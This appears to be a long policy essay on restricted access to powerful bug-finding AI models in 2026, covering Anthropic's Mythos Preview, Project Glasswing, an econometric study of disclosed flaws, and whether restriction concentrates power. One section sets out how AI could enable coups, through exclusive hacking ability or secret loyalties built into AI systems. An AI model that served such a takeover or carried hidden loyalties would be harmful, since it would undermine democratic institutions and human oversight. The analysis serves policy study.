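Counts are the easiest of these measures to provide, and Anthropic already publishes some. A May 2026 column in Lawfare argued that before the government restricts models, it should learn how many zero-days each new model finds, how severe they are, whether software makers patch them and whether the leading developers act responsibly.

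Outsiders can do useful work with even a few totals. When Anthropic's dashboard listed 2,300 reported flaws and 462 public identifiers, *Policy Pulse* (2026) calculated that at most one reported flaw in five had an identifier that administrators could look up. Reports then grew faster than public identifiers, and by November Anthropic had 733 identifiers for 5,087 reports, or at most one in seven.

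The existing counts omit the information most relevant to an equities process. The dashboard covers only open-source software. It does not give the typical wait between confirming a flaw and reporting it, or the number of flaws Anthropic has held at a government's request. Agencies could also publish how many flaws they found with commercial models and how many they kept secret.

Totals are easy to manipulate. A developer could improve its percentage by reporting many trivial flaws or by changing what it counts as a confirmed flaw. Breaking the figures down by severity and age would help, and an auditor could check the definitions.

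Publishing a yearly count of government requests to delay disclosure would reveal nothing about any particular flaw. Agencies might object that even the number is secret. But if a developer had published the count for two years and then stopped, Congress would still know to ask why.

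## What changed when one group of firms got the model first

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, it gave a few large American companies a strong tool that other firms could not use. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London, combines two kinds of records to measure the effect of this early access: public lists of published flaws, which often name the finder, and catalogues of flaws that attackers have used. The study covers 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026.

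### How the comparison works

The study follows 13 firms with access to the model: the 12 launch partners of Project Glasswing, and IBM, which joined in May. It mainly compares them with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of these firms could join later. As a check, the study also compares the 13 with 26 large firms from outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. Mosk ends that comparison in May 2026 because some of the 26 may have got the model when Glasswing expanded in June.

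Comparing the 13 firms before and after April would mix the effect of Mythos with the effects of everything else that changed in 2026. To separate them, economists use a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a group that did not get the treatment from the change in the group that did. This example uses invented numbers.

| | Flaws published per month before | After | Growth |
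|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with access | 20 | 60 | 3 times |
| Firms without access | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times |

If the firms with access had grown only as fast as the others, they would have gone from 20 to 30. They reached 60, so the estimated effect of access is a doubling.

This method works only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the model. Nobody can observe that, but Mosk checked whether it is plausible. The groups showed no significant difference in trend before March 2026, when the launch partners were already trying out Mythos. When Mosk reran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, the method found no effect, as it should.

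### More published flaws, fixed as fast as before

| Measure for the 13 firms | Before the launch | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws published per firm each month | 29 | About 120% more |
| High-impact flaws per firm each month | 14 | About 150% more |
| Share of flaws that attackers used within a month of publication | 1.4% | 0.9 percentage points lower |
| Number of flaws that attackers used | About 6.5 a month in total | No clear change |
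| Time makers took to fix reported flaws | Under 30% fixed within 90 days | No slowdown |

The row on the number of flaws attackers used comes from the comparison with the 26 non-Chinese firms and covers use within three months of publication. A "high-impact" flaw is one that could do more damage than the median flaw, so the label is much looser than "critical".

The extra flaws included both the kind that AI finds most easily and harder kinds. Published memory errors, which are easy for a model to confirm because they make a program crash, roughly doubled. Flaws such as missing permission checks also roughly doubled, although a finder can recognise them only by understanding what the program is supposed to do.

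The firms' own security teams went from about 4 published finds per firm each month to 32. This is the most direct evidence that the model helped, because these teams had it and outsiders did not. However, their finds account for only about a third of the increase. Reports from outsiders tripled, mostly because of people who had no credited finds in 2024.

The averages combine firms with very different results. From June to September, Google published 671 flaws a month, up from 70 before the launch, and Microsoft published 592, up from 100. Together they account for about 70% of the group's increase. The Linux Foundation's numbers barely changed, and JPMorganChase published no flaws in its own products at any time.

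Mosk used reports from the Zero Day Initiative to measure how fast makers fixed flaws. The initiative records when it told each maker about a flaw and when a fix came out. Relative to other makers, the 13 firms' fix times rose by at most about 13%, and may have fallen. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to their users.

These figures exclude unfixed flaws, of which there may be many. Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra published flaws a month. The firms' raw total rose by more, roughly 1,550 a month over the summer, but even at that pace publishing 10,000 flaws would take more than six months. The comparison is loose because the 10,000 came from about 50 organisations, according to TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*, and many were in open-source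 code. Still, it fits Anthropic's view that patching is the new bottleneck.

### How much of the increase was due to Mythos

The size of the effect depends on the comparison.

| Comparison | Estimated increase in published flaws |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | 120% |
| Only the 27 Chinese firms that Mosk identified by name | 90% |
| Chinese firms, with a separate allowance for changes from February 2026 | 63% |
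| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | 40% |

The third row matters because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 to the public in February. Chinese firms could not use that model either, so the headline figure partly reflects a ban on all of Anthropic's models. When Mosk allows for a change in February, the remaining increase for Mythos is about half as large.

The 40% figure is less certain and covers only two months of access. Mosk also found a smaller effect in those two months when using the Chinese firms as the comparison, so the short period probably explains much of the difference between 40% and 120%. The largest increases came after June, when Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger models and sold some of them to the public. For those later months, the comparison with China mostly measures what a firm gains from being allowed to use American AI at all. The 40% figure is a better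 guide to what early access gave the chosen firms over their Western competitors.

With only 13 firms, a single firm could have accounted for the result. When Mosk left out each firm in turn, the estimated increase stayed between about 100% and 140%.

### Why a smaller share of flaws was attacked

The fall in the share of flaws that attackers used doesn't by itself show that defenders prevented any attacks. Suppose firms publish 1,000 flaws and attackers use 14 of them, or 1.4%. If the firms then publish 2,200 flaws and attackers still use 14, the share drops to 0.6%. That drop of 0.8 percentage points is close to the 0.9 that Mosk found.

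Mosk reaches the same conclusion. Both before and after the launch, the 13 firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers used within three months. Microsoft's August update is an extreme case. It fixed 418 flaws, and attackers were already using one of them (Marinho, 2026, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026*).

According to the summary of Mosk's paper, AI helped defenders fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them". This is true of the extra flaws, which attackers do not seem to have used. The paper does not show that attacks fell, although the summary is easy to read that way. Attackers might never have found the extra flaws, or might have found them years later. Mosk calls even the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established", because attacks are rare and 13 firms is a small sample. The data rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

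A benefit could still appear later. Before the launch, attackers had probably already prepared many of the exploits they used between April and September. If the firms have been removing flaws that attackers would otherwise have found next year, the number of attacks should eventually fall.

Publishing more flaws could also have helped attackers, since a patch reveals the flaw it fixes. For the 13 firms, the number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms, roughly matching the rise in published flaws. Yet attackers did not use more of them within three months. Mosk suggests that attackers can handle only so many flaws and choose the most profitable. If so, AI that writes and runs attacks cheaply could remove that limit.

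### Independent researchers moved elsewhere

Once the 13 firms had Mythos, outside researchers who looked for flaws in their products to earn rewards had to compete with internal teams that had a better tool. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had been credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024.

After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than expected, judging by researchers who had not worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the products of other non-Chinese makers. They were as likely as before to report a flaw in a given month, so they do not seem to have stopped looking.

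The change was small in absolute terms. Most of these researchers report a flaw only occasionally, and for those who had mainly worked on the 13 firms' code, the drop amounts to about one flaw every two years. Their reports on that code had also been falling gradually during 2025, so some of the decline may be unrelated to Mythos.

Mosk attributes the move to competition from the firms' own teams. But outside reports to those firms tripled over the same period, so experienced researchers were also competing with many newcomers, many of them presumably using public AI models. Repeatedly losing rewards to newcomers would also give researchers a reason to look elsewhere, and the study does not separate the two causes.

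Skilled people paid more attention to products made by firms without the model. Those firms therefore got some of the benefit, but they also had more vulnerability reports to handle.

### What published flaws cannot show

The study cannot detect a government stockpile of flaws. If an agency finds a flaw with Mythos and keeps it secret, the flaw does not enter the public records, so Mosk's results would look much the same whether agencies had kept none or a thousand. Catalogues of attacks help little, because they include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, and spies try to avoid detection. Even with the rise in published flaws, the stockpile could have shrunk because software makers fixed flaws that agencies were using, or grown because agencies used the same models to find more.

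The same limit applies to flaws that Anthropic or a Glasswing member has found but not yet published. The study covers only what the restricted programme has made public, so it does not show how many of these flaws there are.

Anthropic also chose the firms, which are rich, have large security teams and received free use of Mythos. A water company or a two-person software project might find just as many flaws with the model but fix far fewer of them.

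China's disclosure rules could also have skewed the results, because makers there must report flaws to a ministry. If the government had begun keeping more flaws secret after April, Chinese firms would have published fewer, and Mythos would look more effective than it was. Mosk found no sign of this. Chinese makers published 62 of their own flaws per month after the launch, up from 46 before it, and independent bodies also published more flaws in Chinese products. Public data cannot rule out that China withheld flaws that never reached any database.

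A published fix does not protect anyone until they install it. According to *Flooded Zones Part 2* (2026), after a maintainer releases a patch, companies that build the software into their own products must test the patch and add it to their updates, and administrators must then test those updates before installing them. Mosk's data end before most of this work begins. For people who install updates late, a year with twice as many published flaws could be more dangerous, even if it is safer for everyone else.

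### Epoch AI's count

Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, counted high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 major software organisations. Before the Mythos announcement, the monthly record was about 490. The total reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July.

This supports Mosk's finding that serious flaws increased, not only trivial ones. It is weaker evidence about the effect of restricted access, because the list includes Glasswing launch partners such as Microsoft and Google but also Samsung, SAP and Mozilla, and there is no comparison group. Epoch AI notes that some of the rise may come from greater interest in looking for bugs.

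In a separate analysis in June, Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits. According to a summary of the analysis on jc-aiwiki, it was unclear whether the model was equally far ahead in finding flaws, because spending on the search had surged at the same time. A company that spends ten times as much on an older model may also find many more flaws.

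### The curl test

Daniel Stenberg had a chance to compare Mythos with other AI tools on curl, the download tool he founded and whose development he still leads. The tool has an estimated 30 billion installations across phones, cars, televisions and servers. Stenberg was offered access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation and signed a contract, but weeks later he still had no access. Someone who already had the model eventually ran the scan and sent him the report.

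Mythos examined 178,000 lines of curl's code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were behaviours that the documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it was much better than the AI tools he had already used.

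The table adds the searches before and after that scan.

| When | Who or what searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The 8 to 10 months before May 2026 | Other AI tools | 200 to 300 bug fixes, including perhaps a dozen vulnerabilities |
| May | Mythos Preview | 1 low-severity vulnerability and about 20 other bugs |
| After the Mythos scan | Outside researchers | 18 vulnerabilities fixed in one release, 4 of them medium severity |
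| September | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 1 high-severity vulnerability |
| November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 claimed vulnerabilities, of which curl accepted 5, all low severity |

The May result is weak evidence about Mythos in general. Stenberg points out that curl is only one program and that earlier tools had already removed the easier bugs. Curl is also one of the most carefully checked programs in the world. The result came from a single scan, whereas Anthropic had run its model a thousand times over OpenBSD.

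Later searches produced evidence both for and against his verdict. One of the 18 vulnerabilities had been in curl for 25 years, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, and the Mythos scan had apparently missed it, so outsiders could find flaws that the restricted model had not. But the September flaw, which could let a malicious server run commands on a computer that uploads a file to it, was one of curl's worst in years, and an Anthropic researcher found it with a scanner that did not exist in May. Stenberg says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic does not seem to disclose which model the scanner uses, so it is unclear whether a restricted model found the flaw.

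*Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?*, a review of the sceptics' arguments, also reaches a mixed conclusion. It agrees that Mythos was not far ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on most security tasks, but argues that the sceptics go too far in denying Mythos's lead in finding and exploiting flaws.

curl also shows what the flood of reports costs a small project. By late May, the team was getting more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and Stenberg's wife was worried about his working hours. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July so that they could rest. By November they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to Stenberg.

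Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help to fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to use those flaws. It also means that maintainers, users and attackers all learn of a reported flaw at the same time. More projects may do the same, at least for minor flaws, if private reporting becomes too much work.

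### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic expected competitors to take six to 18 months to match Mythos Preview. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Mythos kept a clearer lead in writing exploits, scoring 57 on a US government test cited by Mosk, compared with 41 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for the best Chinese model in June.

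Some large companies outside the original group were at a disadvantage only briefly. Oracle published an average of 28 flaws a month before the launch, 67 in April and May, and 719 from June to September. It may have joined Glasswing in June, when Anthropic added members without naming them, or it may have used another strong model. Others, such as Intel, published no more than before. Across all 26 large non-Chinese firms, the increase after June was too uneven to distinguish from chance.

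The chosen firms gained the most from restricted access. They found and fixed many flaws that attackers do not seem to have known about, though probably only some of this was due to getting Mythos before their Western competitors. Among outsiders, independent researchers turned to other products, and some large American companies caught up within months. But Chinese makers remained barred from Anthropic's models and had to rely on weaker ones, at least until Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. People around the world who own these makers' routers and cameras share that disadvantage.

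There is no good evidence that early access had reduced the number of flaws attackers used by the autumn of 2026, or that the extra disclosures had helped them.

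## Does restriction exchange widespread misuse for concentrated power?

When a developer restricts a strong model, it keeps a dangerous tool from strangers by keeping it for itself and a few others. The worry about this amounts to an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Restriction keeps strong bug-finding AI from many would-be attackers.
2. It leaves a few holders with knowledge of flaws that nobody else has.
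3. That knowledge gives the holders power over other people.
4. No adequate check limits this power.
5. Therefore, restriction swaps widespread misuse for concentrated power.

Restriction exchanges widespread misuse for concentrated power only if it keeps attackers from getting equally strong tools. If they get them anyway, the public has to live with concentrated power and gets nothing in return, which is worse than an exchange.

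### Premise 1: fewer attackers get the tools

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it wrote that many flaws had survived for years because few people had the skill to find and exploit them. A model that supplies this skill removes that protection. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that vulnerable companies have long far outnumbered the people trained to attack them. If so, a shortage of skilled attackers has limited the number of attacks, and keeping strong models from criminals preserves that limit for a while. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

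It is less clear how much a developer achieves by restricting one model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute published results for a second developer's model on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The second model scored 71.4% on expert-level security tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos. The paper also stresses that the harness matters, meaning the software around a model that divides up a search and checks the results. In its own test, a model found all nine target flaws with the researchers' assistance and none without it.

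Supporters of restriction could cite the same result in their favour, because the assistance took months of design work and specialist knowledge, so a typical attacker would still need the restricted model. But the paper argues that governments worry most about state-backed groups and organised criminals, who already have the skills, and that anyone can copy a harness once somebody publishes it.

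When a second company's closed model matches Mythos, the main result is that two companies have the capability instead of one. Attackers gain much less until one of the companies relaxes its rules, its safeguards fail, or somebody publishes an open-weight equivalent, which took about four months for Mythos Preview. The premise that restriction limits misuse is therefore reasonable for ordinary criminals over a period of months, but weak for a state that can build or steal a comparable model.

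### Premise 2: a few holders know of flaws that nobody else does

Anthropic's backlog is the best support for this premise. In November the company had up to 4,100 confirmed findings that it may not have reported to anyone who could fix them. Other people will have found some of these flaws independently, but probably not most of them.

Restriction prolongs a developer's exclusive access to a strong model, but some exclusive knowledge comes from being the first to build one. A developer that planned to publish its model's weights next week would still have the model to itself during testing and could search any software it liked. Even Z.ai, which published the weights of GLM-5.3, first kept the model to itself and selected partners for two weeks.

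Safeguards can have the same effect after a public release. In December Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models would not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The change is a sensible response to the weaknesses the companies had found, but it also makes it harder for their customers, including honest cryptographers, to find out what the companies already know.

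### Premise 3: the knowledge gives power over others

"Power" covers at least three abilities here, which differ in what the holder has to do and in what outsiders might notice.

| Power | What the holder does | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| To break into systems | Writes an exploit and uses it | Traces of an intrusion |
| To leave others unprotected | Nothing | An ordinary backlog |
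| To choose who gets protection first | Ranks reports and applicants | The order, if the holder publishes it |

Even a developer that would never attack anyone still has the other two powers. Leaving others unprotected is especially easy because it takes no action and looks the same as a staff shortage.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares strong AI models to the hubs of global finance and the internet. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman showed that a state controlling such a hub can cut off its rivals or monitor what passes through. A company that runs a model for customers can similarly refuse them service and may be able to see what they search for.

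Advance knowledge is also worth money. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), cryptocurrency prices plunged and shares in security companies soared around the time of the December warnings about encryption. Anyone who had known since the summer could have traded on that knowledge, although the article reports no such trades.

Woodward and Rogoyski also point out that the AI-run attacks documented by August 2026 used familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. If those are enough to get in, exclusive knowledge of new flaws adds little. That argument is sound for badly defended targets, but exclusive knowledge matters most against well-defended ones, such as a central bank or a defence ministry. The argument has also weakened since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK's hardened test network.

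#### Could it help someone seize power?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group take over even an established democracy. A coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. The paper describes three ways AI could remove that need. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them, people who build AI could give it secret loyalties, or a few insiders could get exclusive access to superhuman abilities in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Restricting the strongest models is most directly relevant to exclusive access.

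The Effective Altruism Forum post *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos* applies the idea to Anthropic's Mythos model. It argues that plotters would not need overwhelming force if they could disrupt important systems at the right moment, and that with Mythos fewer people could do this. The post singles out Glasswing because the partners already run much of the most valuable digital infrastructure.

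Hacking alone is unlikely to be enough to seize power. Plotters might shut down a capital's phone network for a day, but they would then need the police, courts and army to obey them for years. A more plausible danger is a leader who already commands those institutions and secretly uses software flaws that others don't know about to spy on judges, generals and the opposition.

Sharing the model more widely reduces this danger, because each software maker that has it can fix flaws the plotters would need. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several parties access to the strongest systems. On this view, a programme with about 200 members is considerably safer than one limited to a developer and an intelligence agency.

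### Premise 4: no adequate check limits the power

The existing rules are weak because the Vulnerabilities Equities Process binds only government agencies, developers write their own disclosure policies, and no outsider audits the vulnerabilities that developers find but don't report.

But AI developers probably have enough to lose that deliberate abuse is unlikely. Their customers include the makers of the flawed software, so a developer that hid flaws in Microsoft's products would risk losing Microsoft's business. Its employees could also go to the press, and a software maker with a strong model might find the flaws and ask why nobody had reported them.

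But they work only if somebody finds out. Withholding a vulnerability report leaves no evidence, though an intrusion may. And if a government has asked for the delay, employees may face prosecution for revealing it. VandeHei reported that the NSA was quietly reviewing and sometimes slowing unreleased models. He called the approach "smart, proactive thinking" and wrote that no other federal agency has the skill and staff to test them. That is a good reason to involve the NSA, but it also means that few officials outside the agency could tell whether it was misusing what it learned.

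This premise is therefore strongest for the power to leave others unprotected. Outsiders can more easily check the power to choose who comes first, but developers have not always let them. Anthropic named its launch partners in April but not the roughly 150 organisations it added in June.

### Four cases

A holder's power depends on what it has promised, who else has a similar model, and who can give it orders. The table compares four situations.

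| Case | Power to break in | Power to leave others unprotected | Power to choose who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder that always discloses | The holder has it but does not use it | Only through delay | The holder has all of it |
| Two rival holders | Both have it | Mostly over flaws the rival misses | They share it |
| A holder under secret government orders | The government can use it | The government has it, out of sight | The government can direct it |
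| Open release, but few can afford large searches | Many have it, each against a few targets | Weak, because makers can search their own code | Weak, though money still matters |

#### One holder that always discloses

Even if a company promises to disclose every vulnerability it finds, it can't report them all at once, so someone has to decide which software makers wait longest. Anthropic reported about 650 findings a month between May and November. At that pace, it would need about six months to report 4,100 more.

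A developer may also find the promise hardest to keep when a finding is most serious. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. When the weaknesses were in cryptography that people rely on, the company promptly told the US government but said nothing publicly until December, and then withheld the details. Both decisions are defensible, but a developer's record of publishing harmless findings is weak evidence of how it will handle dangerous ones.

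#### Two rival holders

A rival gives an AI developer a reason to report a flaw promptly, because the rival may report it first. But this applies only to flaws that both find. If the rival finds 30% of the 1,000 flaws a developer has found, it could expose the developer's silence about those 300 but not about the other 700.

Rivals can also coordinate, as Anthropic and OpenAI did over the cryptographic weaknesses when they consulted the same government and issued a single statement. Separate announcements might have given attackers more clues, but coordination meant that, for everyone else, the two companies were in effect one holder of the knowledge. A rival in another country would be more likely to disclose such weaknesses, but also harder to work with on a joint repair.

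#### A holder under secret government orders

There is no public evidence that a government has ordered a developer to leave a flaw unreported. The closest reported case is the NSA's request to pause research on cryptography, though Barrett reports that the agency disputes that account. Such an order might not be visible in the developer's dashboard or published policy.

The December announcements show how little outsiders can learn once a government and the developers agree to keep details secret. Johnson noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) that nobody even said whether the weaknesses undermined some of the mathematical assumptions behind the affected standards or broke the standards completely. Clark and Roussi report in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (2026) that European security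 officials and researchers fear having to rely on US intelligence agencies as the final judge of whether European systems are safe.

Of the four cases, this one comes closest to exchanging widespread misuse for concentrated power. An agency with its own reasons to break into systems would control all three powers, and the developer's reputation for openness would help conceal that control.

#### Open release when few can afford large searches

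Publishing a model does not give everyone the same ability to use it. Anthropic's thousand runs over OpenBSD cost under $20,000. If an open model cost about the same to run, a small criminal gang could afford to search one program that its victims use. Searching 1,000 programs would cost up to $20 million, and whoever did it would have to repeat the search as the code changed. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the strongest AI systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Rich companies and governments would therefore still know about more flaws than anyone else.

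If a strong bug-finding model were released openly, the few actors who hold such models could not stop a small software maker from using it to search its own code, and nobody could switch it off. Open release weakens those actors' power over other defenders, but it also gives many more people the power to break into systems.

### A head start for defenders or a gatekeeper

Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made the case for restricted access in *Asymmetry by Design*, a year before Mythos Preview. They proposed "differential access", which means deciding who can use AI hacking abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. Developers would promote the least risky abilities widely, manage access to riskier ones and deny access to the riskiest by default. Some defenders would still get access to the riskiest abilities first,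 so that they could prepare for adversaries with similar tools.

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare the head start that restriction gives defenders to a Covid lockdown, which gives people time to prepare but doesn't cure anyone. China kept the virus out for about two years, then suffered a wave of deaths when it reopened, because its vaccines were less potent and many vulnerable old people were unvaccinated. Restriction could fail in the same way if defenders don't use the time. Ee and Kraprayoon also acknowledge that restriction delays the benefits of new models, makes developers' claims harder to verify and separates AI "haves" from "have-nots".

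The Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech is more worried about the government as gatekeeper. It argues that the clearinghouse and the early review of models expand state control over AI and slow defenders. Its evidence is an older federal program for automatically sharing technical signs of attack. Participation fell by 65% after 2020, leaving 18 federal and 87 other participants by 2024, and a single private platform supplied 89% of the public collection. This record is a good reason to doubt that Gold Eagle will be useful, but a weaker reason to fear it, since a clearinghouse that few companies use would collect little information.

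The group does not object to every restriction. It praises Glasswing for giving the model directly to companies that can repair their own systems, but it wants much broader access and thinks the programme's "club governance" has to change.

US National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August that the administration wanted people around the world to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*. The administration has argued that such models let companies use AI without sending sensitive information to a provider. For a software maker, that information includes its source code and the flaws in it. On the day Cairncross spoke, the White House told developers that its voluntary testing programme would not include open-weight models. Nobody can withdraw these models after release if testers later find a problem.

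Giving everyone the same tools could favour attackers or defenders, depending on how hard both sides search. Murphy and Stone cite a 2019 study by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, which found that extra investment by both sides tends to help attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same independent chance of finding any one of them. If the chance is 10%, the attacker knows of about 9 flaws that the defender has missed. That number rises to 25 at 50% and falls back to 9 at 90%. Open release could therefore make a program less safe at first and safer later, but only if its maker keeps searching as hard as the attackers do and fixes what it finds.

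### Countries and organisations left outside

The US government can quickly cut off other countries' access, as it did in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a letter of 12 June in which the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including those living in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, and companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

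The department exempted some trusted partners from the rule for Mythos on 26 June, and Fable returned to international users on 1 July. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States controlled GPS and could deny it to others in a crisis, so Europe, though an ally, built its own system, Galileo, at great expense. Few countries could build their own frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest negotiating guarantees of access, running models on national computers, pooling resources with neighbours and keeping open-weight models in reserve. But many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and China could restrict future ones.

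Mosk concludes that if developers keep giving new models to selected firms first, the security of a country's software will depend on its access to such models as well as on its ability to build them. Excluded countries may respond by building their own defensive models. This would make their software makers less dependent on foreign models, and it would also increase the number of actors that hold them.

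Small organisations have a different complaint, because many of them could do little with a strong model. Murphy and Stone call them "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. In a UK government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Such firms used to be fairly safe because attackers had better targets, but cheap AI attacks would make more of them worth attacking.

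A rural hospital needs someone to install patches and watch its network more than it needs Mythos. Open release would not provide that person, so restriction is not the main cause of the hospital's weakness. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for tools built for such places and to send engineers to help install them. One US programme is already spending more than $40 million on automated tools that find and patch software flaws in hospitals.

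Restriction more directly harms a small software maker that has the skill to use a strong model but cannot get one. Ee and Kraprayoon note that the first Glasswing partners were mostly large US firms. According to IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators also seem to have been less involved, and developers choose participants without the government's classified knowledge of threats.

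### Restriction, staged release and open release compared

Staged release is a compromise between releasing a model to everyone and restricting it to a few. OpenAI planned a staged release for its Astra model in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The model would be broadly available, but at first only trusted testers would be able to use its strongest hacking abilities.

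The choice between the three policies depends on how quickly software makers fix flaws and when attackers get the model. In this invented example, a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws. Software makers fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month while only selected firms have the model, and 20% once every software maker can use it. Somebody publishes an equivalent open-weight model after four months. Under staged release, only selected firms have the model for the first two months, and then everyone gets a version with safeguards that a tenth of would-be attackers can bypass.

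The table adds up the unfixed flaws that an attacker could find over 12 months. One flaw that stays open for one month counts as 1.

| Policy | Attackers who have to wait for a public model | Anyone who has the model from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction for four months | 2,730 | 6,170 |
| Staged release | 2,300 | 5,520 |
| Immediate open release | 4,660 | 4,660 |

The right-hand column applies to a foreign intelligence service with an equally good model or a thief who has stolen the weights. It also applies to the developer, its partners and any government agency with access, if they misuse the model. Compared with open release, restriction reduces exposure to outsiders by about 1,930. It increases exposure to people who already have the model by about 1,510, because software makers without the model fix flaws more slowly. In this example, the exchange described in the argument's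 conclusion does occur, even if the holders report everything they find.

If each unit of exposure does the same harm, restriction beats open release as long as less than about 56% of the threat comes from people who have the model from the start. Staged release beats open release as long as that share is below about 73%. It also protects better than restriction against attackers who have to wait for the model, unless more than about 39% of them can bypass the safeguards.

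Slow repairs would affect the outcome more than any release policy. In 2026 open-source maintainers fixed about 100 of Anthropic's findings a month, roughly 2% of the 4,450 or so reports that were waiting. If makers fixed only 2% of flaws a month with or without the model, 922 of the 1,000 would still be open when attackers caught up after four months. Restriction would then have only delayed most of the attacks. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* likewise treats trusted access as useful when combined with quick prioritisation and repair.

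Researchers have estimated some of these quantities. Open-weight models have taken between four months and a little over a year to catch up, depending on the measure, and Mosk's study roughly estimates how many more flaws firms publish when they have a strong model. But nobody knows how much of the threat comes from attackers who already have comparable tools, how often determined attackers bypass safeguards outside a laboratory, or how likely a holder is to abuse its position. The example also counts every flaw equally. One secret intrusion into a country's power grid could do more damage than thousands of thefts from small firms, so even a small chance of abuse by a holder might outweigh the benefit.

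### How much of the exchange is avoidable

A developer that builds a model capable of breaking into systems necessarily has that power itself. It can shorten the period in which only it and its partners have the power, but only by giving it to others sooner. Restricting access to such a model therefore does exchange widespread misuse for concentrated power, though the exchange lasts only as long as the developer's lead.

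The power to leave others unprotected is much easier to reduce. To give defenders a head start, a developer must keep its model from attackers, but it could still report every confirmed flaw by a fixed date to the company that could fix it, with an outside auditor checking. Some reports would leak and others would go unread, but criminals would gain far less from these failures than from the model itself.

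As long as people can fix only a limited number of flaws, somebody will have to choose who gets protection first. That need not be one company. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body with members from business and government might eventually take over this kind of work. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear complaints from excluded firms and countries. But if it answered only to the US government, a French hospital or a Brazilian software maker would have little more say than they do now.

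Restricting access to the strongest bug-finding AI can therefore limit widespread misuse without concentrating power as much as it otherwise would. Much of the avoidable concentration comes from keeping the discovered vulnerabilities secret, and governments have the strongest reasons to want that secrecy for the most dangerous ones.
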